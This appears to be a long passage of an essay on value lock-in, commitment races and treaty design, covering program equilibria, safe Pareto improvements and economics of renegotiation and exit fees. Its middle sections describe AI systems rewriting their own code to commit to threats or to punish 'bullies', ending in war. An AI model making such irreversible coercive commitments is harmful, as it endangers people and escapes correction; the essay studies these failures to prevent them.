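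The trend may also have had causes that won't last. Liberal values might have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War and the Cold War. They might have spread because they suit economies that rely on educated workers, in which case they could lose ground once AI makes human labour worthless. Or countries might have adopted each other's values because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely.

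Some changes look like decline by standards that many people hold. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become smaller. If American women had continued to average at least four children, the United States would have more than a billion people today. Forethought accepts that all these examples are open to dispute.

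In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says expert deliberation has probably not been a large force in changing values, so he doesn't expect it to become one. Competition between societies might instead make the fittest values the most common, whether or not they are the best. He suspects that many people want powerful institutions to limit this competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

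In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill's book offers one reply: a society isn't morally better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy, and people mainly improve their moral views through reason, reflection and empathy. Hanson could still be right about what has changed values in the past. If both are right, reason, reflection and empathy are the most likely to improve values but have had less influence than forces that don't reliably improve them.

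*Convergence and Compromise* considers the hope that competition might favour altruists. People who care about future generations as much as themselves tend to save more, and may have more children, so they could gradually come to control most of the world's wealth. But patient people can also be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology, and this selection may take too long to influence the main decisions. The essay also warns that competitive pressures could prevent a good future even if nearly everyone wanted the same one.

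If values drift without improving, there is little reason to freeze them now. Present values would be a product of the same drift, and no more likely to be right than whatever replaced them. Supporters of entrenchment have to explain why past changes improved values and future changes won't.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Even if history hasn't reliably improved values, deliberate reflection with help from superintelligent advisers might. Many moral disagreements depend on mistakes about facts or logic, which AI could correct. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their Forethought essay that even then, most people probably wouldn't come to recognise what is good and want to pursue it.

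They first suppose that moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. AI might then help people find the moral truth, but that truth would probably strike most of them as strange, even alien, and might demand a lot of them. Philosophers known as internalists think that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn the truth, just as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think that someone can hold such a belief without feeling any motivation to act on it. On their view, everyone could learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who accept that they should give more to charity but don't.

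People may not want advice from their more thoughtful selves at all. Someone choosing a birthday gift for their partner might suspect that after thousands of years of reflection they would no longer put their partner's interests above a stranger's. Few would change the gift for that reason. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and people may want the same from AI. Their more thoughtful selves might not persuade them even by explaining their reasons, just as a time traveller could not easily persuade a Sumerian priest to care about online privacy.

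The problem is different if there is no moral truth for people to find. On the simplest antirealist view that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, calling an outcome better only means preferring it. People already prefer different things, so no future can match what all of them want. A more sophisticated version replaces these preferences with what each person would want after ideal reflection. But if nothing outside a person's preferences settles what counts as ideal, people will choose different ways of reflecting and probably end up wanting different things.

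People's present agreement is a poor guide to where their values would end up. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Almost everyone now wants health and wealth because both help with nearly any goal. Once technology has supplied plenty of each, someone who cares only about pleasure may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences may think such a life is hardly worth having. Even two people who came to care only about maximising happiness would have to agree on which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

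Both halves of the argument lower *r*, but neither gives much support to freezing today's values. If realism is true, freezing preserves what matters only if present values are already close to a truth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most people to find alien. They also worry that people will be unwilling to follow that truth, and freezing would make that unwillingness permanent.

The case for freezing values is stronger if antirealism is true. For someone who judges by their present preferences, almost any change is for the worse. But "present values" then means the values of whoever does the freezing, and everyone else has the same reason to resist. Sharing resources and trading, as in the case for binding early, would usually suit all of them better than a struggle over whose preferences become permanent. People whose standard is what they would want after reflection have a further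 reason not to freeze their values now, since they haven't yet done that reflection.

### Protecting the means of correction

A society can also try to lower *d* without reducing *r* to zero. It could entrench free debate and a ban on any single ruler, and leave most other questions open. *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives a reason to expect these protections to help. Moral progress often depends on open debate, which a single ruler can avoid. People who become dictators are also more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

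The figures below are invented, with *p* at 0.7 as before.

| Policy | Chance of losing right values (*d*) | Chance of correcting wrong ones (*r*) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 58 |
| Freeze present values | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Protect free debate and divided power | 0.1 | 0.5 | 78 |

On these numbers, doubt about later judgement is a reason to protect debate and divided power, but not to freeze everything else. The result depends on how well the protections work. If they only reduced *d* to 0.2 and left *r* at 0.3, the third policy would be worth 65, and freezing would be better. Someone 95 per cent sure of their values would also prefer freezing, which would be worth 95 to them, compared with 88 for the third policy.

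Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has used the eternity clause partly to keep many other decisions open. The clause puts democracy beyond amendment, so the court held that any transfer of powers to the European Union must in principle be revocable, and that the other members cannot prevent Germany from leaving.

But conditions for correction aren't clearly separate from substantive values, and the eternity clause protects both. Democracy lets people correct mistakes. Human dignity is a moral value, but a government that may kill or enslave its critics will soon face no debate, so some protection of dignity is also a condition for correction. Dividing the country into states helps prevent rule by one person, though many democracies manage without it.

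Free debate also does little for victims who can't take part. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers might create digital minds that willingly serve others and never complain, even if their servitude is wrong. A commitment that protects only debate would leave such beings dependent on others' sympathy, but protecting them directly would entrench one answer to a disputed moral question.

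Debate could lose its effect once people can design minds. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and newer ones with better views replace them, and in its essay Forethought asks whether moral progress works the same way. If so, that progress could stop once people choose their successors' values, even in a country with perfect freedom of speech, because nobody in the next generation would want to disagree. Preventing this would require limits on which values people may give the minds they create. Those limits would rest on a substantive judgement about upbringing, and many parents and religious communities would reject them.

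Someone must also interpret whatever a society entrenches. The eternity clause is a single sentence, but *Lisbon before the Courts* describes the German court as the only one in Europe to have expanded such a clause into a detailed catalogue. Schonberger (2009) calls the judgment a lengthy account of limits on European integration that the court "purports to derive" from the clause. A worldwide ban on single rulers could expand in the same way. Its enforcer might have to decide whether a company that controlled most of the world's computing power counted as a ruler.

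## How the race to commit first hurries decisions

The cases for binding early, waiting and entrenching present values all assume that the parties can choose when to commit. But a device that lets North and East bind themselves together would probably also let each bind itself alone. If either could gain by doing so first, both would have a reason to hurry, even if both would rather think for longer. In such a commitment race, each side hurries because it fears the other will bind itself first, whereas in Moorhouse's model two powers sign early because their joint gains shrink as the winner becomes clearer.

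### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose North and East both claim the same asteroid belt. Each can insist on having all of it or give way. If both give way, they share it, and if both insist, they fight.

| | East gives way | East insists |
|---|---|---|
| **North gives way** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **North insists** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

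North's best choice now depends on East's, unlike in their earlier race. North should insist only if East is going to give way. So North can win by visibly making itself unable to back down. East then gets −1 if it gives way and −10 if it insists, so it gives way and North gets the whole belt.

East can work this out too. Suppose East is sure that North will bind itself if East waits, which would leave East with −1. If East binds itself now, it gets 0, unless North has just done the same and East hasn't noticed yet, in which case both get −10. If *q* is the probability of such a collision, binding now is worth −10*q* on average, which is better than waiting when *q* is below one in ten. If each side puts *q* at 8 per cent, each expects to lose 0.8 by binding itself and 1 by waiting, so both bind themselves and lose 10.

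They collide because each has misjudged the other. If they had accurate beliefs and neither had a head start, the game would have an equilibrium in which each insists only one time in 19, and they would collide about once in 361 games. But forming accurate beliefs about a rival takes time, and the rival may bind itself in the meantime.

### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in races to commit first. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and will itself give in to credible threats, however unfair. Reputation usually limits both behaviors. For example, a child who hands over their lunch money can expect the bully to come back. But when the stakes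 are high enough, concern for reputation may not prevent a race.

Who commits first, in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on how much each side knows about the other when it decides, so the first to commit may not be the first to act. If East can read North's software and see that North will insist whatever happens, East has a reason to give way even if it has to act a year before North does.

This can leave an agent worse off for thinking first. If North studies East and learns that East will never back down, North's best response is to give way. If North had bound itself before finding out, and East had foreseen this, East might have given way instead. An agent that notices this risk may commit before thinking further.

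Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

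The difference between the two rules can be small. Suppose the systems are dividing a prize that neither gets without a deal. The first values its share in direct proportion to its size, and the second values its share by the square root. The Nash solution gives the first system 66.7 per cent of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8 per cent. If each system has adopted the rule that favours it, their claims add up to 104.9 per cent, and they go to war over less than a twentieth of the prize. Each has locked in its first idea of fairness without setting out to lock in any values.

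Kokotajlo argues that even an AI system clever enough to be dangerous might not see this coming, because the pressure to commit acts on it early, when it may not yet be wise in all the ways that matter. Becoming wiser later won't help if it can no longer change the commitment. The systems would be better off as a group if they all learned more first, but each one gains by committing sooner.

Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight ruinous wars, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo thinks AI could make such threats much easier, because a system could commit itself just by altering its code, and others might find the commitment easier to believe. By contrast, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't bind herself to do it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem,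 and he describes his claims as weakly held.

One proposed defence is to make unfair demands unprofitable without making war certain. Suppose a fair split gives each side 50 and East demands 60. North could accept with a probability just below five-sixths and otherwise refuse. East would then expect slightly less than the 50 it could have got by asking for its fair share. This works if East foresees how North will respond. If East has already bound itself to demand 60 because it expected North to be softer, it can't back down, and the two fight about one time in six. The defence also requires both sides to agree on what is fair, which Kokotajlo's two systems didn't.

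A cooling-off period might help. If a commitment became binding only a month after a side announced it, North and East could notice a clash and withdraw. But each would want the other to withdraw first, so without further rules the race might move to the last day of the month.

### Making each commitment depend on the other

Another remedy is to have each side's commitment take effect only if the other side makes a matching one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how computer programs could do this if they can read each other. In the original race between North and East, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Each can submit a program that compares the two programs' text, holds back if they are identical, and otherwise races. If both submit it, both get 3. If East submits anything else, North's program races and East gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching to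 another program or by submitting first. They don't need a separate penalty, provided that each side does what its program chooses.

Requiring identical text makes the arrangement fragile. If North's programmers add a single space, both programs race, even though they would otherwise behave identically. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It can't run the other program to check, because two programs that ran each other would each wait forever for the other's result.

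Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the same apparent circularity between two FairBots. Under this theorem, when a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both cooperate.

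FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system is sound. It can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. However, it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste because it could safely exploit them. Their alternative, PrudentBot, does exploit them. They also found obstacles to several natural ways of defining a best program. More recently, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studied programs that, unlike FairBot, run each other. These also treat two programs the same if they act the same.

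Even programs that recognise each other perfectly don't settle a dispute like the one over the asteroid belt. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each side gets at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. In Chicken, each side can secure −1 by giving way, so the theorem covers complete victory for either side as well as an even split. Matching programs can make any of these outcomes stable, but North and East still have to agree on one, and each could hurry to submit a program that accepts only the outcome it prefers.

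### Leaving room for what nobody thought of

An updateless agent keeps to the plan that looked best given its starting beliefs, even if later evidence makes another choice look better. Such an agent is hard to pressure into backing down in Chicken, because an opponent who can predict its behavior gains nothing by committing first. But if it adopts its plan during a commitment race, it may know very little at the time. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin look for a way to let such an agent reconsider when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of.

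In their example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who can predict her perfectly. As in the dispute over the belt, winning is worth 0, giving way −1 and a crash −10. Alice plans to insist whatever happens, and expects her opponent to foresee this and give way. She hasn't considered that some opponents are crazy and insist no matter what she does. Then her opponent insists, and she realises this one might be crazy.

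If the probability of a crazy opponent is *p*, always insisting is worth −10*p*, while a plan to give way to an opponent who insists is worth −1. Alice should give way if *p* is more than one in ten. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new possibility and insists anyway, but if she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given it at the start and follows the plan that would then have been best. If her answer is one-half, insisting would be worth −5, so she gives way.

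An ordinary opponent can now exploit Alice by insisting, just to make her wonder whether it is crazy. She gives way and gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. She could refuse to reconsider whenever reconsidering would leave her open to this trick, but then she would crash into opponents who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always both follow the plan that is best by her improved beliefs and protect her from exploitation. They prefer that she follow the best plan and accept that opponents will sometimes exploit her.

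States with a treaty could face the same choice. If North agrees to reconsider whenever East points out a danger the drafters overlooked, East has a reason to keep finding dangers, real or not. But if North never reconsiders, it will ignore the real ones too.

Alice's discovery is about her opponent, and she never asks whether winning is worth as much as she thought. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values. They note that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded if it thinks that staying open could give it preferences it doesn't endorse now. Parfit's young Russian had the same fear when he signed away his estates. An agent with that fear could close its mind to changes in its values, including changes that would correct a mistake.

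The conflict between committing and learning may also be much more general. Information helps an agent choose well, but once its choices depend on a piece of information, others can exploit how it will respond. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned.

Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent never needs to avoid information, because it can always respond to news as its earlier self would have wanted. That makes learning safe, but the agent's responses then depend on its earlier beliefs, which in a race are the ones it had the least time to form. Greater intelligence might help an agent recognise which information it can safely use, but it might not help enough, because the agent's rivals would also be more intelligent and so harder to predict.

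### Keeping a demand but adding a fallback

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) accept that demands may clash and try to make the clashes less harmful. In their example, two people each send an AI assistant to arrange a meeting. There are three possible time slots, and the people meet only if their assistants agree on one.

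| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No meeting | 0 | 0 |

The assistants are programs that can read each other, but this doesn't guarantee a meeting. Suppose each person thinks the other's assistant will probably ask for its owner's favourite slot, but back down if it meets an assistant that can accept only a different slot. Each person then has a good reason to send an assistant that can accept only their own favourite. One assistant insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, so the two people don't meet.

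The remedy is for each program to keep its original demand and add a rule for renegotiating. A program with the rule first checks whether the other program has one too. If so, it checks whether their original demands would clash. If they would, and both rules name the same better outcome, both programs switch to it. Otherwise, they act as they would have without the rule. If both rules name slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of nothing. This kind of change is called a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever their original programs were.

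The first person's assistant can be willing to renegotiate and still insist on slot 1 against anyone who would have backed down, so this willingness need not make its owner look weak. The assistant uses the fallback only when the demands have clashed and the other side has agreed to the same fallback. As long as nobody treats a program worse for having the fallback rule, its owner can't lose by adding it.

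The two sides could still disagree about the fallback. After a clash, for example, both people would prefer either slot 1 or slot 2 to no meeting, so each might name their own favourite again. To address this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list a range of fallbacks it would accept, and this range can depend on the other program. If the ranges overlap, a shared procedure chooses an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

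They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side will be willing to accept enough fallbacks to guarantee both a minimum payoff. A side's minimum is its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least, where an outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The minimum is 1 for each person in the scheduling example and −1 for each side in the dispute over the asteroid belt. A payoff of −1 is as bad as giving way completely, but much better than the −10 each side would get from a fight.

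The proof guarantees nothing better than this. If the first person's assistant also accepted fallbacks that gave the second person more than the minimum, the second person's assistant would have a reason to stop accepting slot 1 and hold out for one of those. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that two sides can get stuck at the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

The guarantee requires programs that can read each other's code exactly and recognise the renegotiation rule. Two states with AI systems whose goals inspectors can't read wouldn't meet this requirement. Both sides must also take part, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time. Each must be certain that the other won't punish it for adding the rule or for accepting the fallbacks that produce the minimum. If two programs seem equally good to a side, it must choose the one more willing to renegotiate.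 The result also assumes a continuous range of possible outcomes, so North and East would need more options than the four in their table. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing several of these conditions to later work.

The rule could also encourage haste. In Chicken, the fear of losing 10 was the only reason not to insist. If each side loses only 1 in a clash, North loses no more by insisting against a committed East than by giving way, and it wins if East gives way. Both sides might as well bind themselves immediately. Each would then get −1 instead of the −0.5 it could have got by sharing the belt. Economists have a similar worry about contracts, where the prospect of renegotiating can change how people behave beforehand. East could protect itself by renegotiating only with rivals that would have demanded as much without the rule, but it would need some way to identify them.

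Somebody also has to adopt the rule before making a commitment that excludes it. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni (2026) warns that AI systems or the people working with them might make such commitments. Powerful AI systems might discover these methods for themselves, which is one objection to this research, but the race could push them to commit before they do. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test AI models for behaviour and reasoning that could rule out this kind of renegotiation.

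Renegotiating programs can resolve a clash between two demands but can't correct the values behind them, because they measure improvement by the payoffs each side had when it submitted its program. If those payoffs reflect a moral mistake, renegotiation may only help both sides act on it more efficiently. If both sides make the same mistake, their demands may never clash, as would have been true of two slave-trading empires that both wanted escaped slaves returned.

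## Whether an agreement must be irrevocable to be credible

Two slave-trading empires bound by a treaty on slavery have no reason to renegotiate it until one of them changes its mind. People who hold the fourth view, bind but allow revision, would then let the parties change the terms together, or let one party leave if it accepts a penalty. Economists who study contracts have found that people are right to distrust a promise with a way out in some cases, but those cases are fairly specific.

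### When both parties must consent

In their original game, North and East each get 3 by holding back, and a device deducts 5 from any party that races. Suppose they add a clause that lets them change the device's instructions if both governments sign. North would still like to race while East holds back, which would give it 4, but it can't gain anything by renegotiating. East would refuse to exempt North alone, because its own payoff would drop from 3 to 0. Neither would agree to switch the device off completely, because both would then race and get 1 each.

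The same clause lets two parties correct a mistake they made together. When North and East learned that holding back was worth only 0.5 to each of them, the device still held them to it, even though going ahead together was worth 1 to each. With the clause, both sign and get 1 each, and they keep all the protection that made cooperation possible.

International law lets the parties to a treaty end it if they all agree. According to *Treaty Denunciation and "Withdrawal" from Customary International Law*, a state that wants to leave on its own must show that the treaty's terms or a general legal rule allow it to.

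Moorhouse's early deals also survive if the parties can revise them only by mutual consent. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* points out that people who sign a contract partly to share a risk lose that reason to keep it once they know how the risk turned out. If North and East agree to split the future equally and North then pulls ahead, North will want to cancel, but the split will stand because East won't agree to change it.

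### How a veto can freeze values

Suppose a treaty guarantees two countries, North and East, the use of digital workers designed never to refuse an order. Twenty years later, North concludes that the workers suffer and that the practice is wrong. North would gain 30 from ending it. East sees nothing wrong with the practice and would lose 10, so it refuses to amend the treaty.

North can offer to pay. Any sum between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off, and a payment of 20 gives each a gain of 10. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining is costless, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever has the legal rights at the start. Forethought's essay on early agreements relies on this theorem in its case where the weaker power pays the stronger one to sign early. If the theorem holds, the original text of the treaty affects only who pays. When Britain abolished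 slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

But bargaining is rarely costless. East may hold out for more, especially if it doesn't know how strongly North feels. Suppose East thinks that ending the practice is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 40 to North, and East can name one final price. A higher price brings in more money but is more likely to be refused, and East does best by asking for 25. North would pay that, since ending the practice is worth 30 to it. If it were worth only 20, North would refuse and the practice would continue, although ending it would gain North 20 and lose East only 10. At that price, half of the deals that could benefit both sides would fail. East would have to bind itself to the price to make it final, and the technology that enforces the treaty would help it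 do so.

Hold-outs are a bigger danger when more countries have a veto. If three countries would each lose 5, North's 30 is twice what it needs to compensate them all. But if each demands 15, North would need 45. Moorhouse expects the same difficulty with any deal among many people, because each can threaten to stay out until the terms improve.

If East considers the practice sacred, it may take any offer of money as an insult, but it might still accept another kind of concession. Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, but legislators routinely promise to support each other's bills. Similarly, North might be able to give up a clause that East has always found offensive. If East wants nothing North can give, North must go on taking part in what it considers a grave wrong.

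North may also have nothing left to pay with. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of the nation's wealth. Most were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse uses this case to show how unequal knowledge can distort early deals. The case also shows a limit of joint revision, because people who have sold their wealth cheaply can't afford to buy it back once they understand what it was worth, and they can't earn the money if AI has made their labour worthless.

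In all these cases the old terms survive when they shouldn't. Pressure can instead replace good terms with bad ones. If East can do 20 units of damage to North by cutting off trade that the treaty doesn't cover, North will sign any amendment that harms it by less than 20 units. Courts can release someone from a contract signed under duress, but only in fairly extreme cases, and no court has authority over two great powers. The veto therefore protects North only if the treaty also limits how East can pressure it.

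The digital workers have no veto. Even when the bargaining goes well, the 30 measures only what North would give up to end their suffering. If North cared less and valued ending the practice at 9, the two countries would have no reason to change anything, however badly the workers suffered.

### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Joint revision does undermine an agreement when its enforcement depends on hurting everyone. Suppose that instead of fining the cheat, North and East's device responds to a violation by disabling data centres in both countries, which lowers each country's payoff by 5. East races while North holds back. If the punishment goes ahead, East ends up with −1 and North with −5. If they both sign a waiver first, East keeps its 4 and North gets 0. Refusing to sign would only make North worse off. If East foresees that North will sign, the threat won't deter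 it.

North could demand payment for its signature. East would pay up to 5 to escape the punishment, and any payment above 1 would make cheating unprofitable. But deterrence would then depend on how well North bargains just after East has cheated.

An agreement meant to influence an outsider may not be credible if the parties can later change it. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) considered a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. It might commit them to high production if the rival enters, which would drive down prices and make entry unprofitable. But once the rival has entered, the firm and its workers would both do better by cutting production and sharing the savings. If everyone has the same information, they will rewrite the contract, so the rival can ignore it. An alliance's promise to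 fight a ruinous war over a small island is similarly hard to believe if its members can release each other from it.

Dewatripont found an exception when the firm or the workers know something the other side doesn't. They may then be unable to agree to a cut that would help both, because neither can trust what the other says about its situation. Dewatripont notes that such ignorance usually makes it harder to share risk, but here it can help them commit against the outsider. *Commitment without Reputation* later examined how far contracts with third parties can bind people who can't rule out renegotiation, and found that much depends on whether the outsider can see the contract.

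A second problem concerns effort that nobody can observe. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) models an employer and a worker who can renegotiate after the worken has chosen how hard to work but before anyone knows the result. Suppose the worker is a manager whose utility from pay is its square root, and who will get 100 if a project succeeds and 25 if it fails. Hard work raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent but lowers the manager's utility by 1. The manager's expected utility is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 from working hard and 7.5 from slacking, so the manager works hard.

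Once the work is done, exposing the manager to bad luck serves no purpose. The risky contract will cost the owner 92.5 on average, but the manager would accept a guaranteed 91 instead, so both gain from switching. But a manager who expects the switch has no reason to work, because he or she will be paid 91 either way. The owner also cannot offer 91 to everybody, since a manager who slacked would have cost only 62.5 on average under the old contract.

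Fudenberg and Tirole conclude that the employer can't be sure of getting high effort. In equilibrium the worker sometimes works hard and sometimes doesn't, and the best contract offers a choice between safer and riskier pay. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, reports that this result holds in models where the employer proposes the new terms, whereas Ma and Matthews found that the original contract survives when the worker proposes them. A treaty could have the same problem if it based East's reward on whether an accident happened years later, because North couldn't see East's safety work. Both might want to settle the reward early, and East might do less safety work because it expected that.

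One remedy is to choose penalties that the victim wants to enforce. If East must pay its fine of 5 to North, North would lose 5 by waiving it and so will refuse. The fine deters East as well as before, and the parties can remain free to revise everything else. This works only while East has something to pay with and hasn't become strong enough to refuse to pay.

Parties can also make a commitment credible by taking physical steps instead of making promises. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts investments in plant and equipment with contracts, which the parties can quickly renegotiate away whenever that suits them both. A firm that has built a huge factory can't make it disappear by signing a document. However, physical steps can also be much harder to undo when they turn out to be mistakes.

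The parties could also restrict joint revision to the future, so that they could change any rule from tomorrow onwards but couldn't cancel a penalty that one of them had already incurred. Treaty law has a weaker version of this. As Helfer notes in *Exiting Custom* (2010), a state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for violations it committed before its departure took effect. An AI enforcer would have to go further and carry out the penalty even if the victim asked it not to. That would do harm after a false alarm, when both sides knew that a sensor had failed. But the parties would be bound only to penalties for past conduct, and could still change what they value.

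### Charging a party to leave

A party blocked by a veto needs a way to leave without anyone's permission. Free exit would destroy the agreement, but an exit fee might keep most opportunists in. Suppose an opportunist gains at most 4 by leaving, while a party that has discovered a grave moral error in the treaty gains 10. With a fee of 6, the opportunist would lose at least 2 by leaving, so it stays. The other party pays the fee and leaves, and is 4 better off. Any fee between 4 and 10 has this effect, and nobody has to judge who is sincere.

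Under the related legal theory of efficient breach, people should sometimes break a contract and pay for the harm. If a party's exit would leave the other side 6 worse off, a fee of 6 means the party leaves only when it gains more than the other side loses. If East receives the fee, it is compensated, but it may also try to make the treaty unbearable so that North will pay to leave.

The method works less well when the two ranges overlap. Suppose an opportunist's gain from leaving is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, and a sincere party's anywhere from 3 to 15. A fee of 6 lets half of the opportunists leave and traps a quarter of the sincere parties. Raising it to 12 keeps every opportunist in but traps three-quarters of the sincere parties.

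An exit fee fails completely when leaving would win a decisive strategic advantage. In Moorhouse's model, each power has 10 units of resources today and would get 5,000 from an even split. A power that could break away and take everything would gain another 5,000. It could refuse to pay a fee after leaving, and even if it had deposited everything it owned when the treaty began, it would lose only 10. The fee is also of little use to a poor country that has discovered a serious wrong and can't afford to act on it.

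A fee also measures only how much a party wants to leave, so it can separate strong motives from weak ones but not moral progress from value drift. Parfit's Russian might pay a great deal in middle age to get his estates back. A government that had come to want slavery could gain 10 by its own standards as easily as one that had come to reject slavery.

### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements have long included escape clauses, a milder version of priced exit that lets a country suspend an obligation for a while, usually with some penalty, without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) models two countries that each want the other to keep its markets open but are tempted to protect their own firms. The pressure to protect them varies unpredictably from year to year, and neither government knows how much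 pressure the other faces.

North and East's repeated game shows why this matters. Holding back is worth 3 a year to each and mutual racing is worth 1. If cheating once would bring an extra *B* and end cooperation for good, a party that counts next year's payoff as a fraction *d* of this year's will hold back as long as

*d* ≥ *B*/(2 + *B*)

In an ordinary year the temptation to cheat, *B*, is 1, so *d* must be at least one-third, as before. If a political crisis raises *B* to 25 for one year, *d* must be at least 0.93. At *d* = 0.9, the country in crisis cheats and cooperation ends, although both sides would have liked it to resume a year later.

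An escape clause can prevent this. If we ignore later crises, future cooperation is worth 18 to each side, so a government in trouble would rather pay any fee below 18 than leave for good. The fee must also be above 1, or both countries will use the clause every year. With a fee between those limits, a country uses the clause during the crisis, pays, and returns. It pays visibly to show that it intends to come back, so an international body only has to confirm the payment, and no outside power has to collect it. If the country doesn't pay, the other side retaliates as it would without a clause.

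In Rosendorff and Milner's model, some agreement with an escape clause is always at least as good for both countries as one without. If the fee for using the clause is too low, the agreement lasts but achieves little. Greater rigidity can make an agreement less durable, though, because when the fee is too high, nobody uses the clause and a severe enough shock eventually ends the agreement.

Escape clauses may also make it easier to reach an agreement. Rosendorff and Milner cite Fearon's 1998 finding that states bargain harder over the initial terms, and delay cooperation longer, when they expect the terms to last. A treaty that an AI system would enforce forever could therefore lead to extremely long bargaining over who gets what. The initial terms matter less if each side can suspend its obligations by accepting a penalty.

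The two researchers assume identical countries, shocks that are independent from year to year, and a game in which no single betrayal is decisive. They acknowledge that unequal countries would disagree about the fee, because countries that cope well with shocks would prefer a higher fee than countries whose governments give in easily to lobbying. The model also deals with temporary emergencies, whereas a country that has come to believe a practice is wrong will still believe it next year. At *d* = 0.9, paying a fee of 6 every year forever would cost 60 in today's terms, so a lasting change of values calls for permanent exit or a new treaty.

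Their evidence fits the prediction that countries use exits more often when the requirements and penalties are lighter. The main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty, required proof of serious injury to a domestic industry. The exporting country could demand compensation, or retaliate if it didn't get any. Governments invoked this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the treaty's antidumping rules, which let them tax unfairly cheap imports without compensating the exporting country, more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments reduced the penalty for using the escape clause by banning retaliation for the first three years.

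These numbers don't isolate the effect of what a government must give up to use each exit, because antidumping and escape-clause cases require different evidence and governments may bring them for different reasons. The figures do suggest that if a treaty has several exits, a government only has to give up what the least demanding one requires.

### How much discretion to allow

An agreement can also let each party use its own judgement within limits, instead of charging for exit. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) asked where those limits should be. They imagine a person deciding today how much freedom to leave herself tomorrow, when she will learn how much she needs to spend but will also be tempted to overspend. Nobody else can check how much she needs.

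Her true need is *θ*, her spending is *c* and her savings are *k*. Today she wants to maximise *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the value of spending and saving. Tomorrow she will maximise *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), where *β* is less than 1, so she will give too little weight to saving. She will therefore spend as much as an untempted person whose need is *θ*/*β*.

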